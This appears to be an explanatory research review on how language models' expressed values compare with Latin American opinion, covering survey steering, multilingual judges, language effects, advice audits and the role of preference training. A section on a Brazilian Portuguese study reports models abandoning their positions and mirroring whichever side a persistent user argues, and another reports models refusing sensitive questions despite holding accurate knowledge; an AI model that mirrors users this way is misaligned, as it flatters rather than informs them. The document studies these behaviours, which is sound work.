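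The simulated respondents were Americans, whom models generally simulate best. Even after correction, a simulated sample of Guatemalans could still contain too few people who both support democracy and would let a president ignore judges.

### What a steered answer measures

If a model scores well when told to answer as a Latin American country or person, that is evidence it has learned something about the population. This knowledge has practical uses, such as trying out a questionnaire before fieldwork, as long as someone checks each question against real answers.

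Steering results are poor evidence about the values a chatbot expresses to its users. People in Montevideo who ask whether a president may ignore the courts write in Spanish, the cue that moved the models' scores for Uruguay least. They do not tell the chatbot to answer as a Uruguayan or attach five survey results. A developer could add these in a prompt that users don't see, but unless one does, the knowledge that steering reveals may never affect the answers users receive.

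## What models say in open-ended answers in Spanish, Portuguese and English

A user in Montevideo who asks a chatbot whether a president may ignore the courts gets several paragraphs in reply. The reply can favour one side without stating an opinion, by putting some arguments first, qualifying others and leaving others out. Questionnaires cannot detect this because they make the model pick an option or give percentages.

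Libovický warns that results from single-word answers may not carry over to longer text. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, cite earlier work by Röttger and colleagues in which models often expressed different values in surveys than in freely written replies. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) adds a reason from survey research to use open questions, which bring out opinions that no preset option covers and avoid the influence of a list of options on the answer.

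### The cost of scoring free text

Someone has to decide what a paragraph amounts to. With thousands of paragraphs, researchers usually give the job to another model, known as a judge. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges on five tasks in 25 languages to see whether their verdicts stayed the same when the language changed. Agreement averaged about 0.3 on a measure called Fleiss' kappa:

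kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0.3 means that the verdicts agree 65 percent of the time, if chance alone would produce agreement half the time. Larger judges were not more consistent, and consistency was lowest in languages with little training text. Spanish and Portuguese have plenty, so judges may be more consistent in them, but researchers have to check this.

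Many studies that use a language model to judge answers don't check the judge separately in each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies that pooled all languages when they checked the judge, or relied on a figure for English. In one of them, the judge ranked the same answers five times, and only 8.4 percent of the top-ranked answers kept their rank all five times.

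### Which replies Brazilians prefer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared models' replies with the replies people prefer. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (Brazil, the United States, France, Italy and India), with each sample representative by age, gender, education and region. The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "What are some productivity hacks?". Each person saw 20 of them, with four short replies to each, and chose the best reply. Professional translators translated everything into Portuguese for the Brazilians.

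Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four replies. One was its default answer. The researchers chose the other three from a batch the model had written to reflect different values, taking one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced reply. In 70 percent of cases, the dimension was one of the two from Inglehart–Welzel. A reply to someone struggling with a loss, for example, could draw on the person's faith or simply say that healing takes time.

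A secular or self-expression reply counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. In every country, scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values.

Then 21 models answered the same requests 20 times each. A judge based on GPT-4o decided whether each answer was more secular, or more self-expressive, than the balanced reply that people had seen. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expression sides. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that 41 percent of people scored at or above both. The other 59 percent preferred replies that were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than those of any model.

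The models leaned the same way in Portuguese, but less strongly and with more variation. The 41 percent figure covers only English answers, so it doesn't show how many Brazilians would find the Portuguese answers too secular.

It also leaves out the reply that people chose most. Brazilians picked Llama's default answer 45 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for Americans and 35 percent for Indians. An even split among the four replies would have given it 25 percent. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices from the main analysis because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other replies, which gave people two chances to choose that side. Including them moved people's scores towards self-expression, but a sizeable group in every country still preferred survival values, and people remained evenly spread between traditional and secular replies. Counting these choices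 would probably raise the match with the models above 41 percent, although people may have liked the default for its style rather than its values.

The scoring also makes models look more extreme than people. A person who chooses the balanced reply scores 0.5. But the judge had to pick the more secular of two replies and rarely recorded a tie, so a model whose answers were always slightly more secular than the balanced reply would score 1. In Portuguese, the judge was right about 90 percent of the time on survival and self-expression values and about 80 percent on traditional and secular values. However, the researchers measured this on replies they had chosen for being clearly different, and ordinary answers are harder to classify.

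The most important result for the question of imported values is that the five countries hardly differed. Brazilians' preferences were distributed much like Americans', so models that were too secular for many Brazilians were also too secular for many Americans. This is a value gap, but it does not count as an imported value in the sense used here. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries looked alike because the requests were everyday and non-political. National differences on the WVS come from questions about God, abortion and national pride, which rarely come up in everyday requests such as those for travel tips.

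The study therefore gives good evidence about what Brazilians like in a reply to a request for a wedding toast or advice on public speaking, but no evidence about what they would want to read on closing Congress. Participants also judged replies to other people's requests, and they might apply different standards to replies to their own.

Asking again would seldom have produced a different kind of answer. Averaged over the models, 15 percent of sets of four answers to the same request included at least one traditional answer, and 30 percent included at least one survival answer. This lack of variety also limits what models can learn from people's choices among answers, as the later section on training discusses.

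### The same request in 16 languages

No Spanish-speaking country took part in that survey. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) covered Spanish, Portuguese, English and 13 other languages, but they compared models only with themselves. They asked 11 models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to write short texts on 14 topics. For each topic in each language, every model wrote ten texts arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten responding to a neutral request, about 74,000 in all.

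The researchers then turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each combination, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish passages arguing for a position from those arguing against it, and used it to place the neutral passages between the two sides. The neutral point is the average position of the neutral passages. If a model's neutral articles on crime in Spanish resemble its passages arguing for "security measures" more than those arguing against them, the neutral point is on the "for" side.

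They divided the variation in these positions among its possible sources. The language row below includes how a language's effect changes with the topic, and the model row includes everything that depends on which model wrote the text.

| Source | Share of all variance | Share of systematic variance |
|---|---|---|
| Differences among the ten neutral passages | 88.0% | |
| Language | 7.4% | 62% |
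| Topic | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model | 1.4% | 12% |

On average, a user who switches from English to Spanish will therefore see a larger shift than one who switches from ChatGPT to Gemini. But no language leans the same way on every topic. Language alone accounts for 1.0 percent of all variance, and its combination with topic accounts for 6.4 percent. The models also shared this pattern, since the average of ten models predicted the eleventh's results fairly well, with a mean correlation of 0.61.

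Both effects are small compared with the 88 percent. The ten neutral passages came from ten different prompts, which varied the genre, the aspect of the topic and a linking word such as "about" or "regarding". Amayuelas and colleagues attribute the spread to the prompts' wording, because it barely shrank when they removed the randomness from the models' choice of words. Some of the spread is probably measurement error, since the classifier places single passages only roughly. A single reply is therefore a poor guide to how a model usually treats the subject in Spanish.

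The table gives average neutral points for seven topics, in standardised units measured from the average of all 16 languages. A positive number means the neutral passages leaned further than average towards the position in brackets.

| Topic | English | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy (democratic governance) | 0.52 | −0.14 | 0.13 |
| Crime (security measures) | −0.14 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
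| Religion (religious belief and practice) | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Gender (gender policies) | 0.23 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| Immigration (migration flows) | −0.45 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Nationalism (national identity) | −0.46 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Healthcare (medical services) | −0.70 | −0.11 | 0.01 |

Answers in Spanish were less favorable to democracy than answers in English, and more favorable to security and religion. Answers in Portuguese matched the English ones on religion, which doesn't support reading the Spanish differences as Latin American opinion. Across all 14 topics, the Spanish pattern was most similar to the Russian one, and the Portuguese pattern to the German one.

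Amayuelas and colleagues also tested the idea directly. They matched 11 topics to WVS questions, averaged the answers from the countries where each language is spoken, and checked whether those averages correlated with the neutral points. No topic showed a reliable correlation, though with only 16 languages the test could have missed a real but moderate one. The test also combined Spaniards, Chileans and Guatemalans into a single figure for Spanish.

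Translation explains some of the differences between languages. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the prompts' fixed phrases only once, so the effect of Spanish can't be separated from the effect of these particular Spanish words. Replacing the linking word with another from the same set moved the neutral point by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.28 for changing the language. So a gap of 0.1 between Spanish and Portuguese means little, but word choice is less likely to explain the gap of 0.66 between English and Spanish on democracy.

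One Spanish speaker rated 97 of the neutral passages without seeing the classifier's scores. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.31 for individual passages but 0.70 for topic averages, so the averages in the table are more trustworthy than the score of any single passage.

Each model supplies both ends of its own scale, so a neutral score of zero doesn't mean that a Peruvian would find the text balanced. If a model argued weakly against security measures in Spanish, the whole scale would shift. Tests with an external scale have a different problem. *Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) found that a DeepSeek model's answers to the Political Compass Test varied across more than 30 languages, but the test makes the model agree or disagree with statements that someone else chose.

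The neutrality study gives clearer evidence of which way models lean in a second test, which measured how well they argue each side when asked. A judge compared 12,318 pairs of passages for and against the same position and rated 14.5 percent uneven. In those pairs, models gave better help to the side in favour 11.5 times as often as to the side against. The imbalance was worst on gender, immigration and climate change for every model. Models also hedged more when arguing against a position than for it in all 16 languages.

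Those three topics closely match the signs of self-expression values that Zhang and colleagues told their judge to look for, which included gender equality, welcoming foreigners and environmental protection. Two quite different study designs therefore gave similar results. A Mexican who wants help writing against a gender policy can expect a more hesitant text than one who wants to defend it. How often this happens is less certain, because another judge rated only about 3 percent of a smaller set of pairs as uneven. The researchers checked 12 of the two judges' disagreements by hand and agreed with the first judge in 11, but they had no independent raters grade the pairs.

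### Advice on personal dilemmas

People also ask chatbots for advice, which can express values that an article doesn't. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a woman's husband and both their families expect her to give up her career. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. The prompts represented users from ten countries, including Brazil and Mexico. Two judge models scored each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

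| User | Local language, no country named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |

When the prompts were in English and named no country, the average score was 4.23. A Mexican or Brazilian who writes in their own language therefore gets nearly the same individualist advice as an English speaker. Adding "I am from Mexico" lowered the score by half a point, but naming Brazil in Portuguese prompts did not lower it. Each figure is based on only 30 replies, and the two judges' scores had a correlation of just 0.575. The judges knew the user's country, which might have affected how they scored Brazilians compared with Mexicans. This can't explain the drop for Mexico, because they knew the country in every condition.

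The audit's main finding is that this advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion, on a scale from 1 to 5. To measure the gap, the audit matched each dilemma to a WVS question, put each country's average answer on the same scale, and subtracted it from the advice score. The published figures imply gaps of about 0.89 for Brazil and 0.17 for Mexico.

The exception was a dilemma about workplace authority, in which the user believes a manager has made a harmful decision but works where open objections seem disrespectful. The models' advice here was 0.26 points *less* individualist than the survey figure. The audit concludes that the models' advice favours autonomy in private life and deference at work, perhaps because professional advice on the internet is cautious.

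That conclusion doesn't hold up, because the survey question isn't about workplaces. The audit measures authority with item 71 of the WVS's seventh wave, which the catalogue entry for the American data, World Values Survey (2024), lists as confidence in the government. The audit therefore counts people who distrust their government as individualists who would stand up to a manager. Brazil scores 4.93 on this item and Mexico scores 5.00, the top of the scale, so no advice to a Mexican could have scored as more individualist than the country's survey result.

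Other comparisons have the same fault. The audit uses item 75 to measure attitudes to women's careers, but the entry for the German data, World Values Survey (2023), lists it as confidence in universities. Amayuelas and colleagues classify item 31, which the audit uses to measure obedience, as a question about gender. The conversion to a common scale also looks wrong, since Mexico's average could reach 5.00 only if every Mexican respondent had given the same extreme answer.

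The gaps for Brazil and Mexico therefore can't tell us how far advice departs from local values. The individualism scores for Brazil, Mexico and the United States quoted earlier from the same audit can't either, because they average the audit's five survey items. The advice scores don't depend on those items and remain informative. They show that models give individualist advice to Brazilians and Mexicans, but not whether they would want something else.

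### Brazilian issues, asked and argued

Users often reply to a model's answer, and the model may then change its position. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, tested this in Brazilian Portuguese with 13 models. Most of the researchers work at Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company that makes two of the models, Sabiá-4 and Sabiazinho-4. The 38 topics include abortion, racial quotas, a wealth tax, the existence of God and whether former president Jair Bolsonaro deserves an amnesty over the attacks in Brasília on 8 January 2023.

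Claude Opus 4.6 played the user in five-turn conversations. In the direct version, it asked the model for its opinion and pressed harder each time. In the debate version, it argued a case and never asked for an opinion. Each topic had one user who agreed with a claim, one who disagreed and one who was undecided. Another model then judged whether the final reply agreed, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused.

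A model counted as holding a position if it took the same side with at least two of the users and never took the opposite side. It counted as mirroring if it agreed with the user who agreed and disagreed with the one who disagreed. The table shows the share of the 38 topics in each category for six models. On most of the remaining topics, the model was inconsistent or opposed whatever the user argued.

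| Model | Position, asked | Position, debate | Mirroring, asked | Mirroring, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 55% | 24% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 61% | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2 | 55% | 61% | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 21% | 55% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 11% | 21% | 87% |
| Sabiá-4 | 40% | 8% | 61% | 92% |

The median rate of mirroring across all 13 models was 50 percent when the user asked and 79 percent when the user argued. Nogueira and colleagues describe a two- to threefold rise, but these medians differ by a factor of 1.6. Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly resisted mirroring the user. Sabiá-4, which was made in Brazil, was among the models that mirrored the user most.

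Models also dropped positions on authority and redistribution in debate. Seven of the nine larger models opposed an amnesty for Bolsonaro when asked directly, but only three still did in debate. Sabiá-4 and Grok 4.2 opposed a wealth tax when asked directly, but sided with whoever was arguing in debate. Most of the larger models supported same-sex marriage when asked directly, but several of them mirrored the view of whoever was arguing with them in debate.

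Results for single topics are unreliable, but totals over many topics are steadier. When Nogueira and colleagues reran 148 conversations with the same settings, 79 percent got the same verdict, so about one in five would change by chance. Four judges all agreed on 70 percent of a sample of conversations, and at least three agreed on 91 percent.

It is less clear whether real users would have the same effect. Opus 4.6 argues fluently and doesn't tire, and few people prepare statistics and international comparisons for a chat. The researchers compared Opus with a weaker simulated user, Sabiazinho-4. When the model had been neutral, Opus persuaded it 84 percent of the time and Sabiazinho 77 percent. When the model already had a view, the figures were 71 and 59 percent. Even the weaker simulated user usually succeeded, but both were language models instructed to press their case. The judge may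 also have counted a concession to a good argument as agreement with the whole claim.

Nogueira and colleagues didn't compare the models' positions with a Brazilian opinion survey, so their study can't show whose values those positions resemble. It shows that a default answer is only part of what users experience. Suppose 60 percent of Brazilians support a policy, 40 percent oppose it, and all of them argue their side with a model that always ends up agreeing with the user. Its final replies would split 60 to 40, giving it a perfect alignment score even though it has no consistent position on the policy.

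In a sample of the direct conversations, the models had taken a side in their answers to 96 percent of undecided users by the fourth turn. A model's own lean therefore matters most for users without a view.

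## Whether preference training causes the gap

Chatbots' everyday answers lean towards secular and self-expression values in both Portuguese and English. A common explanation is that this lean comes from the raters. If most of them are English speakers from outside Latin America, and people tend to pick replies that fit their own values, training on their choices would move a model away from Latin American opinion.

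Other parts of model development could produce the same leaning. The model may have learned it from the text used to train the base model, or from the example answers that taught it to behave like an assistant. The rules developers write about how a model should treat contested subjects could also contribute. Many developers use another model as the rater, and that model may pass on its own leaning. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they call for different remedies. Recruiting raters in Bogotá would do little about a leaning that came from the example answers.

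### How training enlarges a majority

Developers usually convert raters' choices into a reward, a number for how good a reply is. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into scores:

share of raters who prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

If 60 percent of raters prefer reply A, the difference in reward is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405. The formula uses only the shares, so it gives the same number whether all raters slightly prefer A or 60 percent strongly prefer it and 40 percent strongly prefer the other reply.

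Training then makes high-reward replies more common, with a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the mathematically best outcome of this trade-off. For two replies it comes to:

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × exp(difference in reward / penalty weight)

If 60 percent of raters prefer reply A and 40 percent prefer reply B, the effect of training depends on the penalty weight. For a model that starts out giving the two replies equally often, a weight of 1 raises the odds of A to exp(0.405), or 1.5 to 1, which matches the raters' split. A weight of 0.1 raises the odds to about 58 to 1, so the model gives A about 98 percent of the time and users rarely see the reply that 40 percent of raters preferred.

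An all-Peruvian panel would flatten Peruvian opinion in the same way. The raters' nationality matters when the majorities in two countries differ, as in a hypothetical case where 70 percent of Americans but only 40 percent of Peruvians prefer reply A.

| Americans among the raters (the rest are Peruvian) | Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, penalty weight 1 | Model gives A, penalty weight 0.1 |
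|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 67% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 10% | 43% | 43% | 6% |

With the weaker penalty, replacing a mostly American panel with a mostly Peruvian one reverses the model's usual answer. When the panel is split evenly between Americans and Peruvians, the usual answer is still the one most Peruvians like less, because the majority of Americans who prefer it is larger than the majority of Peruvians who prefer the other.

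This happens only if the two countries disagree about the replies they are comparing. On the everyday requests that Zhang and colleagues tested, Brazilians and Americans made similar choices, so exchanging one group for the other would have changed little. The result also depends on how often the model gave each reply before training. If it gave reply A only 20 percent of the time, training on the choices of the panel that prefers A by 60 to 40 raises this to 27 percent with a penalty weight of 1 and to 94 percent with a weight of 0.1.

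Real training only approximates this ideal, but experiments show the same enlargement. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open base models on survey answers from pairs of American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. On questions covered in training, the models gave the larger group's answers more often than its share of the data would suggest. On other questions, they shifted in the same direction, but less. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the original mix.

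Training on example answers alone enlarged the majority about as much as some forms of preference training did, so an enlarged majority does not prove that preference training caused a particular model's leaning.

Feedback from English-speaking raters could also affect the answers Latin American users get in Spanish. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) describes an experiment that pushed two multilingual models towards left-wing or right-wing views. On most issues, their opinions shifted by similar amounts in every language tested.

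### Who does the rating

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) reports that the raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. OpenAI published these raters' demographics, but most human-written preference datasets since then don't include them. For most chatbots, nobody outside the company knows what share of the ratings came from Latin America.

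Even InstructGPT's raters would be poorly described as American. A devout rater in Southeast Asia may reward a secular reply because the company's guidelines call for it. Her choices would then reflect the company's values more than her own or her country's.

Research datasets draw on more of the world. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes the PRISM dataset as containing 8,100 prompts about values from people in 75 countries. But the number of countries doesn't show how many contributors were Latin American. In the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues, one participant in five was Brazilian and none came from Spanish-speaking Latin America.

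Developers can put their written rules into guidelines for raters, give them to a model that does the rating, or train the language model on them directly. Some developers have consulted the public about the rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a set. If a developer adopted rules written this way, Americans could shape the answers that Peruvians receive even if every rater were Peruvian. No before-and-after study appears to isolate the effect of written rules on a model's values, so this explanation is the least tested.

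### Nine models before and after

Ryan, Held and Yang ran the best-known test of how further training changes how closely a model resembles different countries. They used nine open models, all now old: two base models (Llama 2 and Mistral), three that had also been trained on example answers, and four that had gone through preference training as well.

The researchers used 245 questions that representative samples had answered in seven countries: the United States, Brazil, Germany, Australia, China, Jordan and Nigeria. They compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of respondents in each country who chose it. Then they calculated how much closer the model was to Americans than to respondents in each of the other six countries.

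The base Llama 2 model was 0.3 percentage points closer to Americans than to Jordanians, while Llama 2 Chat, the version with further training, was 4.5 points closer to Americans. In the comparison with China, the difference grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The base model was 2.5 points closer to Nigerians than to Americans, but the chat version was 3.5 points closer to Americans. The other models showed similar trends.

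The difference between how closely the models matched American and Brazilian opinion stayed about the same, as it did for Germany and Australia. If Anglophone feedback had pulled the models from Brazilian towards American opinion, that difference should have grown. The models could still have moved away from Brazilians and Americans by the same amount. The study included no other Latin American country.

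The study's results for Jordan, China and Nigeria also cannot be attributed to American raters. Of the four models with preference training, only Llama 2 Chat learned from people's choices. Meta did not release the version from before its preference training, so the effect of that training cannot be separated from the effect of the example answers. The other three, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, learned from GPT-4's judgments. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 partly on human feedback, so some raters' values may have reached these models indirectly.

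Ryan and colleagues also tested two models from Chinese companies. One of them, Yi, was trained on example answers but had no preference training, which uses raters' choices between replies. Its answers also moved away from public opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria relative to the United States, and preference training can't explain that shift.

Another of their experiments tested whether a chatbot adopts the preferences of the model that scores its replies during training. The researchers gave the scoring model used to train the chatbot Starling 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and inserted 181 countries into the answers. The scoring model's ranking of countries closely matched how favourably Americans had rated them in a 2017 poll, with a correlation of 0.926. But Starling did not adopt these preferences, and its own ranking stayed close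 to those of other models built on Mistral.

Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward has little influence on a model's answers about subjects missing from the training requests. If few requests concern presidents who close Congress, the raters' views on that subject may never affect the model, whatever the raters' nationality.

Preference training can affect answers on a wider range of subjects when the rewards consistently favour one value. Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of cultural contrasts such as individualism versus collectivism. The models' answers also shifted on questions about work and family, which the training had left out. A consistent preference for personal autonomy could affect advice on many subjects, while a preference for American flags may not spread to other topics.

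### Example answers

Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' opinions through each stage of training. They trained separate copies of each of four base models on two popular collections of example answers. WildChat consists of people's conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca consists of tasks and answers written by a model. At regular intervals, the researchers asked the models 550 questions about contested subjects, adapted from PRISM, and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply was supportive, neutral or opposed.

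The example answers changed the models' positions quickly. On immigration, the share of neutral replies from a small Llama model rose by 38 percentage points after training on WildChat, mostly in the first tenth of training. When the same base model trained on Alpaca, the neutral share rose by only one point and the supportive share by 15. The collections differed in the same way, with 72 percent of the relevant WildChat material neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's supportive. Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views.

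WildChat's effect also shows how one company's choices can spread to another company's model. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the dataset's neutral tone to GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides. A model trained on those conversations learns to do the same, even if its own developer has no rule about immigration.

Next, the researchers gave the models preference training with two widely used datasets. They report minimal changes in values, which they attribute to the chosen and rejected replies differing mostly in style. But with one dataset, UltraFeedback, supportive replies on climate change rose by 27 points under one training method, 20 under another and one under a third. Two of the models that Ryan and colleagues tested were also trained on UltraFeedback.

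Preference training had a larger effect when the paired replies clearly disagreed. Bhatia and colleagues had a model write opposing replies to 9,453 requests and marked either the supportive or the opposed ones as preferred. When the supportive ones were preferred, supportive replies on immigration rose by 53 points under DPO, which learns directly from the pairs. They changed by no more than two points under PPO, which uses a separate reward and the penalty described above. A weaker penalty allowed larger shifts, as the formula predicts.

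English-speaking raters can therefore change a model's values, but mainly when they choose between replies that differ in values. If both replies are equally secular, a devout Guatemalan rater cannot express a preference for a religious one.

Example answers are also overwhelmingly in English. Ryan and colleagues identified the languages in two collections of them. Tülu 2's collection included 33,091 passages in Spanish (2.5 percent) and 9,376 in Portuguese (0.7 percent). Zephyr's had 876 in Spanish and 23 in Portuguese, out of nearly 1.5 million. Most of Tülu 2's non-English passages came from people's conversations with ChatGPT, so even the Spanish examples largely trained the model to answer as ChatGPT does in Spanish.

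A model can also pass on a leaning through answers that contain no opinions. Liu and colleagues took models they had trained towards one of two American groups and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests, one each of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They then trained smaller models on these answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models leaned towards the same group as the model that taught them, even though some came from a different model family. The smaller models were trained on answers, not ratings, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about feedback from GPT-4. But it suggests that developers can't make machine-written training data neutral just by removing the political questions.

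### The original text

If the pretraining text were the main cause, base models should already lean the way chatbots do. The base models that Ryan and colleagues tested gave answers closer to those of Nigerians than to those of Americans, which counts against this explanation. But base models often answer survey questions badly. A model that spreads its probability almost evenly over the options will resemble whichever public is most divided, even if it has learned nothing about that public.

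The same problem affects comparisons of political leaning. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports Rozado's finding that most chatbots leaned left on political quizzes while their base models were fairly neutral. A base model that picked its answers at random would also land near the centre, so this difference may not mean that further training caused the lean. Faulborn and colleagues also found that one such quiz exaggerated a chatbot's leaning.

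Another way to test the explanation is to train a model further on text from the population being studied. Nguyen and Ahmad included AceGPT, a small model whose developers had done this with Arabic text to represent Arabic-speaking culture. It gave too few usable answers to be placed reliably on the cultural map, and even a lenient analysis showed no movement towards Arab values. This is weak evidence against the original training text as the cause, because a modest amount of added Arabic may not outweigh what a model learned from far more English.

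Further training also changes models from different developers in different ways. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares base models with their further-trained versions on situations where a cultural norm conflicts with a user's preference. Further training moved Llama most strongly towards allowing the preference and Qwen slightly in the same direction, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards following the norm. A uniform influence from English-speaking raters would not produce opposite shifts, so any explanation of the gap has to consider what each developer did.

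### Suppressed or missing knowledge

Further training could also hide information a model has about a population. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) compared answers from 26 models with survey answers from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused a question, they examined the probabilities it assigned to the answer options at the start of its reply.

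On sensitive subjects such as sexuality and gender, these hidden answers were slightly closer to public opinion than the answers models gave freely, with average scores of 0.718 and 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match. Of 29 sensitive questions, 11 fitted a pattern of suppression, in which models often refused to answer but had fairly accurate information. On nine others, the models answered readily but misrepresented public opinion, and on the remaining nine they did well. More preference training made one model family refuse more often but barely changed the accuracy of the answers it did give.

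Part of the difference between hidden and open answers may come from the questions' topics. Models refused questions about homosexuality most often. They readily answered questions about gender equality but mostly got them wrong. When Zahraei and colleagues widened the test to 222 questions, the difference in average scores did not hold up.

The distinction between suppressed and missing knowledge is useful in Latin America, but the balance between the two may be quite different there. Suppression appeared on a narrow set of subjects that safety training targets, and the region's disputes over courts, congresses and public ownership are mostly outside that set. Some current models, such as GPT-5.4, also rarely refuse to answer, so refusals can suppress very little of their knowledge.

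GPT-5.4's predictions of local opinion were closer to the real thing than its own answers were, but nothing blocked the model from answering, and by default it gave answers that differed from its predictions.

Another result from the Middle East and North Africa seems more likely to recur in Latin America. When asked in Arabic, models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5 percent of questions, compared with 46.5 percent in English. Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that Spanish pulls a model towards an average of Spanish-speaking countries.

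In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, the further models were trained towards one side of a cultural contrast, the worse they became at taking the other side on request. Most failures occurred because the models could no longer identify which of two answers matched the view described in the prompt, not because they refused. If preference training in English strongly favoured individualism, it could therefore make instructions such as "answer as a Guatemalan would" less effective, as well as changing the default answer.

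A short round of practice in matching answers to views restored the ability in a Llama model, raising its success rate from near zero to over 90 percent while leaving its default answers largely unchanged. This suggests that preference training had made the knowledge hard to access but had not erased it, although the practice closely resembled the test. Commercial training also combines many aims, so it may never push a model toward one value as strongly as these experiments did.

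### Newer tests that include Latin Americans

Newer before-and-after evidence covers Brazil but concerns the spread of opinion more than its direction. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) used successive versions of one model, from the Llama 3.1 base model to the finished Tülu 3. Each version simulated WVS respondents from 12 countries, using a profile of each person's age, religion and general values. The six test questions included ones about confidence in the government and in churches.

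The table compares the spread of the simulated answers with that of people's real answers. A value of 1 means the spreads are equal. The five Western countries are the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Australia, and the other seven include Brazil.

| Version of the model | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After example answers | 0.81 | 0.43 |
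| After preference training | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After training on checkable tasks | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The base model's answers varied too much everywhere, by the same amount in both groups. Training on example answers removed about half of the overall spread and created the gap between the groups. Preference training restored a little of the spread.

Some of what disappeared was probably noise, because the base model predicted individual answers about as well as the next version did (50 and 51 percent correct). Always choosing each question's most common answer would have scored 53 percent. Ziaei gives separate figures for Brazil only after another round of training, on WVS answers. After that round, the simulated Brazilians' answers had 55 percent of the spread in real answers, compared with 73 percent for Americans and 11 percent for Nigerians.

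Training on different data can also bring a model's answers closer to those of Brazilians. *PLURAL* (2026) introduces a global dataset for training models on values. Further training on it reduced two Qwen models' error against Brazilian survey answers by 6.0 and 6.7 percent, more than any of the alternatives tested. This doesn't show that the old ratings caused the error, because the new data could equally be correcting a leaning from the original training text or the example answers.

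An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would start with one base model and one set of example answers, and have raters in the United States and Peru judge the same paired replies. They would then train one copy of the model on each country's ratings and compare both copies' answers with public values in the two countries. No published study appears to have done this with Latin American raters.

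The claim that preference training causes the gap is so far only partly established. Preference training can change a model's values, and it can make a model give nearly the same answer every time even when only a modest majority of raters preferred that answer. It is unproven that Anglophone raters created the gap with Latin Americans, and the one direct comparison, with Brazil, shows no sign of it. Studies that separate the stages of training suggest that example answers, many of them written by other models, are a more likely cause.

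## What models and datasets built in the region change

If a chatbot's leaning comes from its training text or the example answers it was trained on, Latin American developers could change it by choosing both themselves. The most ambitious attempt is Latam-GPT, an open model that Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) launched in February 2026 with about 60 partner institutions. It correctly answers slightly more questions about the region than a comparable Meta model. No published study appears to have tested whether its answers to opinion questions are any closer to those of Latin Americans.

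### How CENIA built Latam-GPT

CENIA built Latam-GPT from Llama 3.1 70B, a base model that Meta released in 2024. The project's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, describes Latam-GPT as "built entirely in the region" (*LATAM GPT*), which is true only of the data collection and the training. Florez (2026), who leads the first stage of training, explains the choice to adapt an existing model in *Latam GPT*. Florez estimates that this takes six days on 128 specialised chips and costs about $360,000, while training a model of the same size from scratch would take 39 days and cost $1.2 million.

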